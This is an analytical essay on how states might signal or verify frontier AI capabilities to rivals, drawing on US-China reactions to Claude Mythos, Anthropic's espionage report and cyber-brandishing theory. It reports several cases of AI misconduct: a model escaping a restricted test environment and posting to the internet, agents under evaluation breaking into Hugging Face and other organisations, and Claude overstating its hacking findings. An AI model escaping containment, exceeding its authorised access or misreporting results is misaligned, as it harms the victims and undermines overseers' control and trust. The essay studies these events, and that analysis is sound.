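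President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model a wake-up call for American industry. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek's products from government devices on security grounds, though they might have done the same with a less capable Chinese chatbot. The Chinese government embraced the company, and its founder attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs in February 2025.

American officials also came to attribute the performance of Chinese models to copying more than to skill. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, according to The Korea Times. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and the practice common. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, accepts that distillation happens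 but argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that it does not account for all of the models' quality. The origin of a Chinese model's capabilities hardly matters to a government assessing what the model can do today, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether Chinese companies could keep up if American ones stopped the copying.

### The espionage report of November 2025

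In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic said the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The report was also a capability claim, because it implied that a publicly available model could do most of a hacking team's job.

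Only Anthropic had the full logs. It did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other security teams would need to look for the same intruders. Security researchers immediately complained about this, and some also doubted the percentage of the work attributed to Claude. Dan Tentler, quoted by Ars Technica, refused to believe that attackers were getting models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work. The percentage also depends on whether one counts actions or skill, since a person who picks the targets and approves each break-in may perform a tenth of the actions but contribute much more than a tenth of the skill.

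Beijing rejected the accusation. It routinely denies conducting cyber operations (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Some part of the Chinese state would know whether Anthropic had identified the hackers correctly. If it had, that part of the state could also judge the capability claim better than any Western researcher, because it had seen how much work its own people had to do. But Beijing would have issued the same denial either way, so outsiders cannot infer from it what Chinese officials had concluded. In Washington, a House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, which commits Congress to very little.

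### Claude Mythos Preview: the announcement and its first readers

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it claimed that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. In some cases, it said, the model had written working attacks and chained several flaws together without help. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* mentions a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a common video library, and says the model once escaped from a restricted test environment and posted information to the open internet. Anthropic declined to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems.

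Those partners and the American and British governments could check the claim, but most other governments could not. tportal's *Što se kuha iza zatvorenih vrata kineskih tech divova?* reports that Claudia Plattner, president of the German cybersecurity agency, told members of parliament in a closed meeting that the agency had to rely on information from Britain and the United States. Even so, German authorities warned of significant disruption, and American officials briefed banks, according to it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning*. They acted mostly on second-hand evidence from the company or its partners.

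Chinese technology writers also had no access to the model, and Anthropic was an obvious target for their mockery. Amodei is well known in China for supporting export controls, and some people there call Claude "anti-China AI". Yet ChinaTalk's survey of the coverage found grudging respect and few vocal doubts about the model's capabilities. The cynicism it found concerned Anthropic's commercial motives. A writer for Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic announcing that evil nations would soon have the same capability and then selling protection to customers who shared its values. Another popular account, Cyber Zen Heart, interpreted the restricted release partly as a statement about pricing, ahead of a possible stock market listing.

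The Founder Park joke takes the capability for granted, because a protection racket works only if the threat is real. The writer went on to worry that once the best models were no longer sold, trailing labs would be unable to copy them or even learn how they worked. Censors would have had little reason to suppress ridicule of an American company, so the scarcity of such ridicule suggests that many of these writers believed Anthropic. However, they are not officials, and their readers include many programmers who already used and liked Claude.

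Doubt was more open in the West. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that people testing the new cyber models on real systems found that the models might still need considerable human expertise to direct them and check their results. The testers disputed how much of the work the models did alone, not whether they found flaws. Researchers had challenged the espionage report on the same point.

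The claim to a lasting lead weakened first. Soon after the announcement, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* relayed reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. On April 30, 23 days after the announcement, UK AISI published tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The result showed that a claim to a unique capability can quickly become outdated, but it did not narrow the American lead over China, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both American.

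### What governments said about Mythos, and what they did

The first sign of interest from China came privately, within weeks. In April, on the sidelines of a Carnegie Endowment meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff and pressed them to let China use Mythos. Anthropic refused. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report, reports that the request was not official, but that unnamed American officials thought it practically certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed it. The Chinese embassy said it did not know about the exchange.

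The White House took the approach as a sign that Beijing would try every route to the model. The approach is weaker evidence that Beijing believed Anthropic's claims, because a government that doubted them would have wanted access just as much, to test them. Chinese officials gave a defensive reason, arguing that China needed such models to find flaws in its own critical infrastructure. That reason is consistent with either believing or doubting the claims.

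The US administration was in a public feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models and had banned federal agencies from using its technology. Yet the Treasury scrambled to get access to Mythos, according to Keegan's *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*, and the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use it. A foreign analyst would reasonably give more weight to agencies seeking out a product their own government had banned than to anything in Anthropic's announcement.

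On June 12 the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company switched both off for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Two weeks later the department allowed Mythos 5 to go to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). Because the order cut an American company off from its customers, it looks like a costly signal that Washington believed the models were highly capable. But given the feud, the administration might have issued the same order for a weaker model to punish Anthropic.

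A capability claim made the same month grew as it was repeated. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems in hours. The Economist printed the remark, and La Jornada Net's *Mythos, la IA que humilló a la NSA* described the event as a humiliation for the agency. By June 23 TechNews' *Claude Mythos 攻入美國安局系統傳聞發酵，外媒澄清模擬環境紅隊測試* (2026), a Taiwanese report, carried a clarification that this had been a security exercise in a simulated environment. The difference is large because success against a prepared target may not show that a model could break into a real system. An analyst in Beijing who read only the first version would have overestimated the model, and reading the clarification as well might have made the analyst less willing to trust later claims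 by American officials.

In China, too, some of the people raising the alarm had a commercial interest in doing so. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China must not leave in American hands alone. His company would be a natural supplier of a Chinese equivalent. But the government was alarmed as well, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, and it pushed domestic companies to match Mythos. In August one of them, Z.ai, claimed to have matched it.

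*China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, a Bloomberg story published by The Business Times on August 4, gives the clearest account of Chinese officials' concerns. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said officials feared that the United States would use models like Mythos as weapons, and asked why Anthropic was denying China access to them for normal purposes. Beijing was planning no immediate action against American AI companies, but it was drawing up possible responses, including sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese developers first. The industry ministry had already warned in July of security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Dima (2026), in *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*.

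On September 13 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in a signed article in China Cyberspace, an official journal. He presented the models as evidence that AI was making it much faster to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He gave no example of an attack and did not accuse anyone of using either model against China (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*).

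The gap between April 7 and September 13 is 159 days, or a little over five months, though the Korea Times dates the article to September 12. Another official may have named the model earlier, so the delay was at most that long. Many estimates of the American lead are about the same length. A leading state that waited for a minister to acknowledge its model in print might therefore find that the rival had nearly caught up by then. In this case, a Chinese company was already claiming in August that it had caught up.

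The delay is a poor measure of when Beijing was convinced, however. The approach in Singapore suggests that somebody in China took the model seriously within weeks, and the pressure on Chinese companies must have preceded Z.ai's claim. Officials also had a reason to delay speaking publicly. According to The Business Times, Beijing wanted to keep relations fairly warm before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24. Chen, as head of a security ministry, also stood to gain from warning of a foreign threat, whether or not his analysts had confirmed it. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that he used the article to call for more party control over AI and stricter government supervision.

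The unnamed sources may also have timed their disclosures. The story of the Singapore request appeared in the week Trump was due in Beijing, and the story of official anxiety appeared seven weeks before Xi was due in Washington. American officials gained from portraying China as desperate for the model, and Chinese officials gained from portraying the refusal as unreasonable. Both accounts may be true, but both sides had reasons to exaggerate how impressed Beijing was. The published texts have named authors but were written for an audience. The public record contains no Chinese assessment of what Mythos could do, and it shows no decision that Beijing would have made differently if it had thought the model was a bluff.

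Beijing seems to have been worried by Mythos and yet conceded nothing. It may or may not have been behind the request in Singapore, but it pushed Chinese companies to match the model and drew up possible retaliation. That would be a discouraging precedent for a leading state seeking concessions, though no American official had publicly asked for anything in return for restraint with Mythos.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

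On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests for AI, published two scores for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on ARC-AGI-3. In this test, the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it can keep in view as it plays. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% with one using features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

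OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation treated 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models and said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Next Web ran the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model". The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized such claims, disputed that Astra was AGI.

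Both scores are useful to a foreign government. It needs the standard harness score, 62.7%, to compare Astra with a Chinese model. The 99.9% is arguably closer to what the United States could do with Astra, since an American agency would use the best tools available. But the argument over the 99.9% made it easy to dismiss both scores, even though 62.7% was far above earlier results. The foundation had scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July, and no leading model had reached 1% when it launched the test in March. Sceptics would have had less to criticise if OpenAI had presented the 62.7% first and then explained the higher score.

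The quarrel was among researchers and journalists, so it isn't evidence of how any government judged the scores. Chen's article came out ten days later, but the OpenAI model he named was the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. A security minister may care more about a model built to break into computers than one that is good at games.

### Warnings read as containment

American companies usually make their most dramatic capability claims as warnings, which they pair with policy recommendations. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless developers slowed down. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

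China's foreign ministry and state media responded to the second part. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, who warned on September 14 that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. On the podcast, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, argued that Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem.

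The timing supports her, because Guo complained of fearmongering one day after Chen, the minister of state security, had warned that American models endangered Chinese infrastructure. If the two men were expressing one position, it was that the models are dangerous and that Americans talk about the danger to hold China back. Chen's article fits this reading. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* notes that he did not mention the American calls to slow down, and that he warned of countries using an AI advantage and the language of national security to justify controls on technology.

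On August 30 Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster and often used to signal official thinking, had already demanded "a clear distinction" between real security threats and mere competition. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account also demanded that the United States prove, before any substantive talks, that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. That would be evidence about American regulation rather than about what the models can do.

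Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) offers an explanation for the suspicion. It describes political analysts in Beijing who read the same blogs and papers as their American counterparts but use balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what Americans do. Zhang thinks they often miss how sincerely people like Amodei hold their beliefs. When she told a well-informed Chinese acquaintance that Amodei simply thinks AI will bring enormous power and that democracies should therefore have it first, he found this almost too simple to be credible.

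Zhang's main example is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, which went viral that September. Liu wrote that he distrusted Anthropic and that letting it control the most advanced AI would be like letting Hitler have the atomic bomb before the Allies. He also expected AI to write code in his specialty as well as he does within six months to a year. His hostility seems to rest on a belief that AI will be enormously powerful, and he cites it as a reason to keep building open models.

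Mint reports that engineers at leading Chinese labs see an existential threat from AI as remote, and that some think the technology is too immature to pose one. Zilan Qian, quoted in the same report, suggests that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because they work closer to the frontier. If so, the leader's warnings are least convincing to people who lack the experience behind them.

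A leading state faces a practical difficulty when the same speaker vouches for a capability and asks for restrictions that would hurt the listener. A company that wanted chip controls would issue frightening warnings whether or not its models justified them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by The Korea Times, asks what cooperation could look like if Washington wants China's help on safety while denying it advanced computing power. Beijing may believe a claim about an American model and still treat the person making it as an adversary, which seems to be roughly what happened in Chen's case.

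### When the leader doubts its own lead

People in the leading state may also misjudge its lead. Qian argues that many Americans believe China is catching up, whatever the benchmarks show. She uses the term "but China" bundle for the reasons they give for discounting those results. Some of these reasons concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data), while others concern its outputs, such as commercial products, the use of open models and the spread of AI through the economy.

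Qian answers several of them with figures. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite the attention given to those who return to China. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so American and Chinese labs begin by training on much the same, mostly Western, material. Recent gains also depend more on later stages of training, which use specialised data. Qian cites an estimate that these stages will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024, and she judges that the Chinese industry supplying such data is at a very early stage.

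She thinks the bundle reflects people's anxiety, which leads them to seize on whatever evidence confirms it, and that many are still shocked by DeepSeek R1. If she is right, one vivid, checkable success in January 2025 outweighed all the less vivid results that followed. If a surprise can change perceptions of the follower that much, it could presumably do the same for the leader.

Qian may be too quick to treat the fear as psychological. Chinese companies have closed particular gaps quickly, and someone who worries about the next two years has good reason to look at electricity and talent as well as current scores. Benchmarks also leave out some of what matters to users. Webster suggests defining a lead as the tasks that a given user can do with one country's models but not the other's. By that definition, China leads wherever someone needs a strong model that runs on their own machines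 without the developer's permission. A ministry that wants to run AI on an isolated network might care more about that than about a seven-month gap on an index.

Commercial interests add to the distortion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used fear of China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, the chief executive of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". The article acknowledges that some of those making the argument believe it.

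Chinese executives have publicly conceded the American lead. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Z.ai (then usually called Zhipu) warned that the gap might be widening. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that speakers blamed limited computing power and American chip controls, as one would expect from companies that want more chips and more state support. The industry in both countries has something to gain by stressing the other side's strength.

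If Chinese officials share the executives' view that the United States is ahead, they would learn little from an American demonstration that proved only that. They would learn more from evidence of how large the lead is and what Washington could do with it. American politicians make both harder to convey when they warn that China is about to win, because a rival can quote those warnings to dispute American claims.

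## Entering a rival's networks and telling it privately

A leading state could demonstrate its AI on a rival's computer networks. The AI would get into a few of them without disturbing anything, and the state would then privately tell the rival's leaders where to look. Scholars of cyber conflict call deliberately displaying such a capability "brandishing."

Leaders often claim cyber capabilities without showing any evidence of them. *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing* (Healey, 2023) cites President Biden's public remark about Vladimir Putin and American cyber capability: "He does not know exactly what it is, but it is significant." In May 2026 President Trump said he had told Xi Jinping in Beijing, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about", according to Latin Post's *Trump Acknowledges U.S. Cyber Operations Against China* (2026). Both claims were probably true, but a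 president with no secret access could have made them too.

If the state names a particular system and describes what its AI left there, the rival's engineers can check the claim, because they hold the logs and know what should be on the machine. Since the system belongs to the rival, the state can't have built an easy target for the demonstration.

Privacy should also make it easier for the rival to give way. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, distinguish the secrecy hackers need for an operation to succeed from secrecy about who was responsible, which is a political choice once the operation is over. A state that admits responsibility only to the victim gives up the chance to impress other countries, but the victim can then concede without facing pressure at home to retaliate.

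The same secrecy makes it hard to know how often this works. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that outsiders cannot tell whether a government gave in to a private threat or changed course for its own reasons. The public record may therefore understate the number of successes, or there may have been hardly any.

The message also has to reach the rival's leaders. Harris (2013), in *Hacking for changing could revealing cyber capabilities prevent cyber war*, quotes a report by Martin Libicki, a scholar of cyber conflict, on the most obvious method, which is to break in, "leave a calling card, and hope it is passed forward to national decision-makers". The card may not be passed forward, because a security team that finds one on a network it was supposed to protect has good reason to clean up quietly. Telling the rival's leaders directly avoids this problem, though they will still ask the same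 security team whether the claim is true.

### Whether a revealed access is a lost one

An access is a working way into one particular network, and a rival will try to close any access it learns about. Libicki's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities* (2013), the report that Harris quotes, argues that a specific display is likely to make the target redouble its efforts to find the flaw or work around it, which makes the capability harder to use. Missiles do not have this problem, because a rival cannot disable a missile by seeing it on parade.

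Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, accept the objection and try to use it to make a threat credible. They imagine a state that privately sends a rival's leaders a demand, along with details of a flaw in the rival's systems that the rival had not found. The state deliberately gives up that flaw and threatens the rival with whatever tools it still holds. They think the rival learns that those tools are probably at least as good, and can tell how much the state cares about the demand from the value of what it gave up.

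The argument has the same structure as Spence's inequality, because bluffing requires a larger sacrifice than honest signaling. A state with 50 accesses that reveals two gives up 4% of its stock, while a state with only two gives up everything. But the rival sees only the two, and a desperate state might well use its last two to look as though it had 50. The rival also can't treat the two as a fair sample of the rest, because the sender picked them. Neuman and Poznansky's first inference is safe only if the sender usually holds back its best tools, which a bluffer cannot do.

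Healey disputes this objection. He agrees that revealing a capability prompts the rival to start fixing its networks, but he thinks the fixing is slow. Nearly a year after the discovery of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, at least about a quarter of downloads of the software were still of vulnerable versions. One US federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw. Healey also cites research at RAND, a think tank, on 5.2 million attempts to exploit known flaws, in which 66% of the exploits used flaws at least five years old. Organisations take an average of 75 days to contain a breach after they detect it. Three months after the discovery of the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian spies got into many American agencies through a software supplier, the US government would say only that it had "largely" removed them.

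An access that takes two months to close is still useful in a crisis that lasts two weeks. But most of these figures describe ordinary organisations that have to find the problem themselves. If a foreign leader tells a government which machine to look at, the government can unplug it the same afternoon. Healey concedes that capabilities expire fastest against a narrow target such as a single department, and a private demonstration would normally have one. His evidence supports the weaker claim that the rival will take months to find and close the accesses it has not been told about.

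### Fifty accesses, two revealed

Suppose a state has 50 accesses to a rival's networks and reveals two. The rival closes those two and searches the rest of its networks. If the accesses are independent, meaning that finding one doesn't help the rival find another, the search might close 30% of the remaining 48, leaving the state with about 34.

If all 50 accesses depend on one method, such as the same flaw in the same product, almost none survive, because the rival studies the two it knows about, works out the method and checks every other machine for it. In an intermediate case, the 50 might depend on five methods, with ten accesses each. If both revealed accesses use the same method, the rival closes all ten that depend on it and 30% of the other 40.

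| How the 50 accesses are related | Closed through the revealed method | Left after the search |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2 | About 34 |
| Five methods, ten accesses each | 10 | 28 |
| One shared method | Nearly all | Almost none |

The 30% is invented, but the order of the rows does not depend on it. The state also may not know which row it is in. Neuman and Poznansky consider this one of the main risks of their proposal. In response, they quote Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said that hackers very often have to make a tool by hand for a specific target. If people made each access separately, for a different machine, losing one should not mean losing the others. This is less clear for AI, because thousands of copies of one model may exploit the same kinds of flaw and leave similar traces. A rival that had studied two of the model's intrusions closely might learn to recognise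 the rest.

AI could also make the loss matter less. In the first row, the state ends up 16 accesses short of where it began. A human team that opens two a month would need eight months to replace them, while an AI that opens four a day would need four days. A state with such an AI could reveal accesses freely. Doing so would be a weaker signal of resolve, because the state gives up little, but stronger evidence of capability. For example, the state could wait until the rival announced that it had cleaned its networks, then reveal two accesses opened since the clean-up. This would alarm the rival more than learning of a single failure, because it would show how fast its defences fail.

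Skilled teams can do something similar if they have enough time. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports research tracing a three-year operation by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, against government, defence and infrastructure networks. The operation must have begun before AI agents could do much hacking on their own. The rival may also have AI. If its models find and repair flaws as quickly as the leading state's models find and exploit them, the leading state might soon go from gaining four new accesses a day to one a month.

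### Doubts about cyber operations as signals

Erica Borghard and Jacquelyn Schneider argue in an essay for Good Authority that cyber operations make poor signals. The receiver has to notice the operation, work out who was behind it and understand what it meant, at the right moment in a crisis. Victims often mistake an intrusion for a routine fault. They may also find it too late, which Borghard and Schneider think happened when China reportedly got into India's power grid during the two countries' border confrontation in the Galwan Valley. Most operations do no visible damage, so a state sacrifices little by carrying them out, and they are weak evidence of its resolve. In war games, players often try to send cyber signals, but their opponents miss them or dismiss them as incidental.

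A private conversation deals with most of these problems, because the sender picks the day, gives its name and says what it wants. Borghard and Schneider themselves suggest pairing cyber operations with private messages, since even covert military action can work as a signal when leaders talk at the same time. Their example is from 2016, when President Obama used a hotline to warn Putin against interfering directly with the results of the American election. Talking privately doesn't answer the objections that the sender gives up little by intruding and that the effect of an intrusion soon fades.

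A 2017 article by Borghard and Shawn Lonergan concluded that coercion is less likely to work in cyberspace. In the classic theory, coercion works only if the target knows that it is suffering because of something it did and that the suffering will end if it stops. Secret operations usually fail both conditions. A private message can meet the first by stating a demand, but the second is harder to meet because a rival that complies has no way to confirm that the leading state has left its networks.

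It is also hard to work out how much damage access to a system could do. Libicki's 2013 report noted that getting into a system is not the same as making it fail. In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, Libicki (2018) argues that, unlike a missile, which threatens anything within its range, a cyberattack capability exists only against particular systems, and even its owner cannot be sure of it before trying. The harm depends mostly on how long the victim takes to recover, which neither side may know. Leaders bold enough to need deterring tend to be optimists, so they can tell themselves that the attack will fail or that engineers will quickly repair the damage.

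A rival's leaders can also play down the threat to their public. Libicki recalls that Mao Zedong called American nuclear weapons a "paper tiger" to encourage the Chinese not to be cowed by them. A leader could say this more plausibly of an attack on computers, which produces no mushroom cloud. Libicki adds that a government truly afraid of cyberattack would already have paid for better defences, so one that hasn't is probably not very frightened. That inference is less safe if the threat is new, because a rival that learns this year that AI can break into its ministries' networks had no reason to pay for defences against it five years ago.

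Brandishing a capability can also spoil secret uses of it. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models sabotage that works only if the victim blames itself, though it does not model brandishing. The model was built with Stuxnet in mind. Stuxnet was malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran while the instruments showed nothing wrong. Iranian officials fired scientists, and one participant in the operation said the aim was to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid".

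In the model, a government is pursuing a project worth V to it, with a probability b of success that it cannot observe directly. It sees only test results. Its opponent threatens sanctions that would cost S if the project continues. If sabotage were impossible, the government would give up whenever b was below S/V. Hidden sabotage divides the test results by 1 + γ, so the project looks less promising than it is. Let p be the probability the government gives to its opponent lacking the ability to do this. When sabotage does happen, the government gives up whenever b is below

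S / (V × [p / (1 + γ) + (1 − p)]).

If S/V is 0.3 and sabotage halves the results (γ = 1), a government that sees only a 20% chance that its opponent can sabotage it (p = 0.8) gives up projects whose true chance of success is as high as 50%. If it puts that chance at 80%, it gives up only those below 33%, barely more than the 30% without sabotage. The paper keeps the government's suspicion fixed when bad results come in, although they should increase it. Allowing for that, and treating all values of b as equally likely, lowers the two figures to about 45% and 32% but doesn't change the pattern.

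A leading state that proves it can get into the rival's laboratories should therefore expect the rival's scientists to blame it for every later failure. Bluffing is worse, because the rival will allow for sabotage that isn't happening. In this example, a rival that wrongly sees an 80% chance that the state can sabotage its work will continue any project whose results suggest a success rate above 17%. Without that belief, it would have dropped every project below 30%.

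### The Geneva meeting of December 2024

The best-documented case of a government privately hinting at its access to a rival's networks involves China. The hacking group Volt Typhoon had been getting into American infrastructure since mid-2021, on the mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with important US bases. Microsoft and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, published reports on the group on May 24, 2023 (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026). Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Chinese officials had blamed a criminal group or accused the Americans of an overactive imagination, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

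In December 2024 a Chinese delegation met officials of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva for half a day. Public knowledge of the meeting comes from an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report that relied mostly on unnamed American officials. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) quotes the report's central passage, in which Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in the Chinese foreign ministry, indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military backing for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues directly said that China was responsible.

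The Americans were startled. A former official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" but said that most of the delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan (Schneier, 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). Others who later heard about the meeting agreed. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, thought an official would say such a thing only on instructions from the top of Xi's government (WLS-AM, 2025, *China admits conducting cyberattacks against US*).

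If the American reading is right, Beijing had shown something about its intentions but nothing new about its capability. The United States had already found the intrusions and had been removing the hackers for more than a year. Neuman and Poznansky's method would have required Wang to give some sign of access that the Americans had missed, and he gave none. He also did not show that the hackers could have turned anything off, or kept it off. Nor did the meeting establish that the remark was an admission. A diplomat might also say "These incidents are a consequence of your Taiwan policy" while believing that patriotic hackers were responsible, or while trying to move the conversation on to Taiwan.

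The ambiguity was presumably deliberate, since it let Beijing warn Washington while still denying everything in public. But it also left the Americans to infer both the admission and the threat, and a delegation less familiar with Chinese denials might have missed them.

There is no public sign that the warning reduced American support for Taiwan. The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks* describes relations worsening afterwards, largely because of a trade war, and senior Trump officials promising more aggressive cyber operations against China. The secrecy lasted about four months. A state that demonstrates its abilities privately to save its rival's face has to trust officials on both sides not to talk. Trump, for example, told reporters on the flight home what he had said privately to Xi.

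### The 2019 reports about Russia's power grid

In June 2019 the New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling computer code inside Russia's electricity grid, partly as a warning. The paper said that the National Security Council had declined to comment but had raised no security objection to publication, which made the story look like an authorised message. President Trump then denied the story and called it a "virtual act of treason". The Kremlin's spokesman said that the report pointed to the hypothetical possibility of a cyberwar.

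The report was more explicit than the remarks in Geneva about the capability and the target. But it identified no power station or file, so Russian engineers had less to work with than American ones, who already had a list of compromised machines. A search that found nothing could have meant that the code was well hidden or did not exist. The president's denial made the message even harder to interpret.

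Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* describes such disclosures in general as costly signalling. In its account, the Trump administration publicised operations against Iran and Russia through unnamed but probably authorised sources, and the publicity made the tools harder to use again. By that standard, the United States gave up little with the grid story. The story prompted Russia to search but didn't reveal where to look, so the United States probably lost fewer accesses than it would have by handing over two real ones. Because the story was public, Putin also could not have changed course without seeming to give in.

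### Showing that an AI did it

A break-in proves that the leading state had access to the rival's networks. Elite human teams also get such access, as the Stuxnet and SolarWinds operations showed, so the rival may simply conclude what it already knew, that the state has good hackers.

If the AI broke into the ministry of the sceptical analyst in the earlier example, she would be certain that the ministry was vulnerable but still undecided about the AI. She could rule out a prepared target and commercial exaggeration, but not a hidden human team, selected successes or inside information. The chance of a false success would fall only from 30% to 23%, so her belief would rise from 20% to 49%, only slightly above the 43% it would reach after a recording.

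Only scale, speed and simultaneity point clearly to AI, and even they can mislead. An expert would need 20 hours to complete an attack on UK AISI's test network. At that rate, breaking into 200 networks in two days would take some 250 experts working eight-hour shifts, and the United States or China could assemble that many for a single operation. Breaking into 2,000 networks in the same time would take 2,500 experts, which is much harder to believe, but no state wants to give up its access to 2,000 networks to make a point.

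An intelligence service could also collect accesses over several years without relying on AI and reveal them all at once, so the rival would need evidence of when each intrusion began, from logs that the intruder had not been able to alter. A single operation can also open many networks, as the SolarWinds operation did. To show that it had not just found one lucky flaw, the state would have to reveal accesses that used unrelated methods, which are the ones it would least want to lose. More convincing proof that an AI did the work would therefore require the state to give up more of the access the AI had gained.

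Simulations avoid these losses. Keinonen and Halunen's *Options for Signalling Cyber Deterrence Using Cyber Capabilities* lists three ways for a state to demonstrate cyber power: revealing victories in real cyber battles, showing force inside another state's networks, and disclosing selected capabilities in a simulation. UK AISI's 32-step network test is a simulation, and its evaluators know that a model did the work, which a real break-in leaves uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview completed the test in three of ten attempts, and a later version of the model completed it in six of ten.

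Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still come out ahead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The success rate matters less when a state can run many copies of the model. If five attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99% when each has a 60% chance, and 83% when each has a 30% chance. The British network had no defenders, but on a real network four failed attempts might alert them before the fifth succeeded. A rival could reasonably accept every published result and still doubt that the model would get into its defence ministry's network.

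Some of the evidence from 2026 comes from breaches of real organisations that were not meant as demonstrations. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

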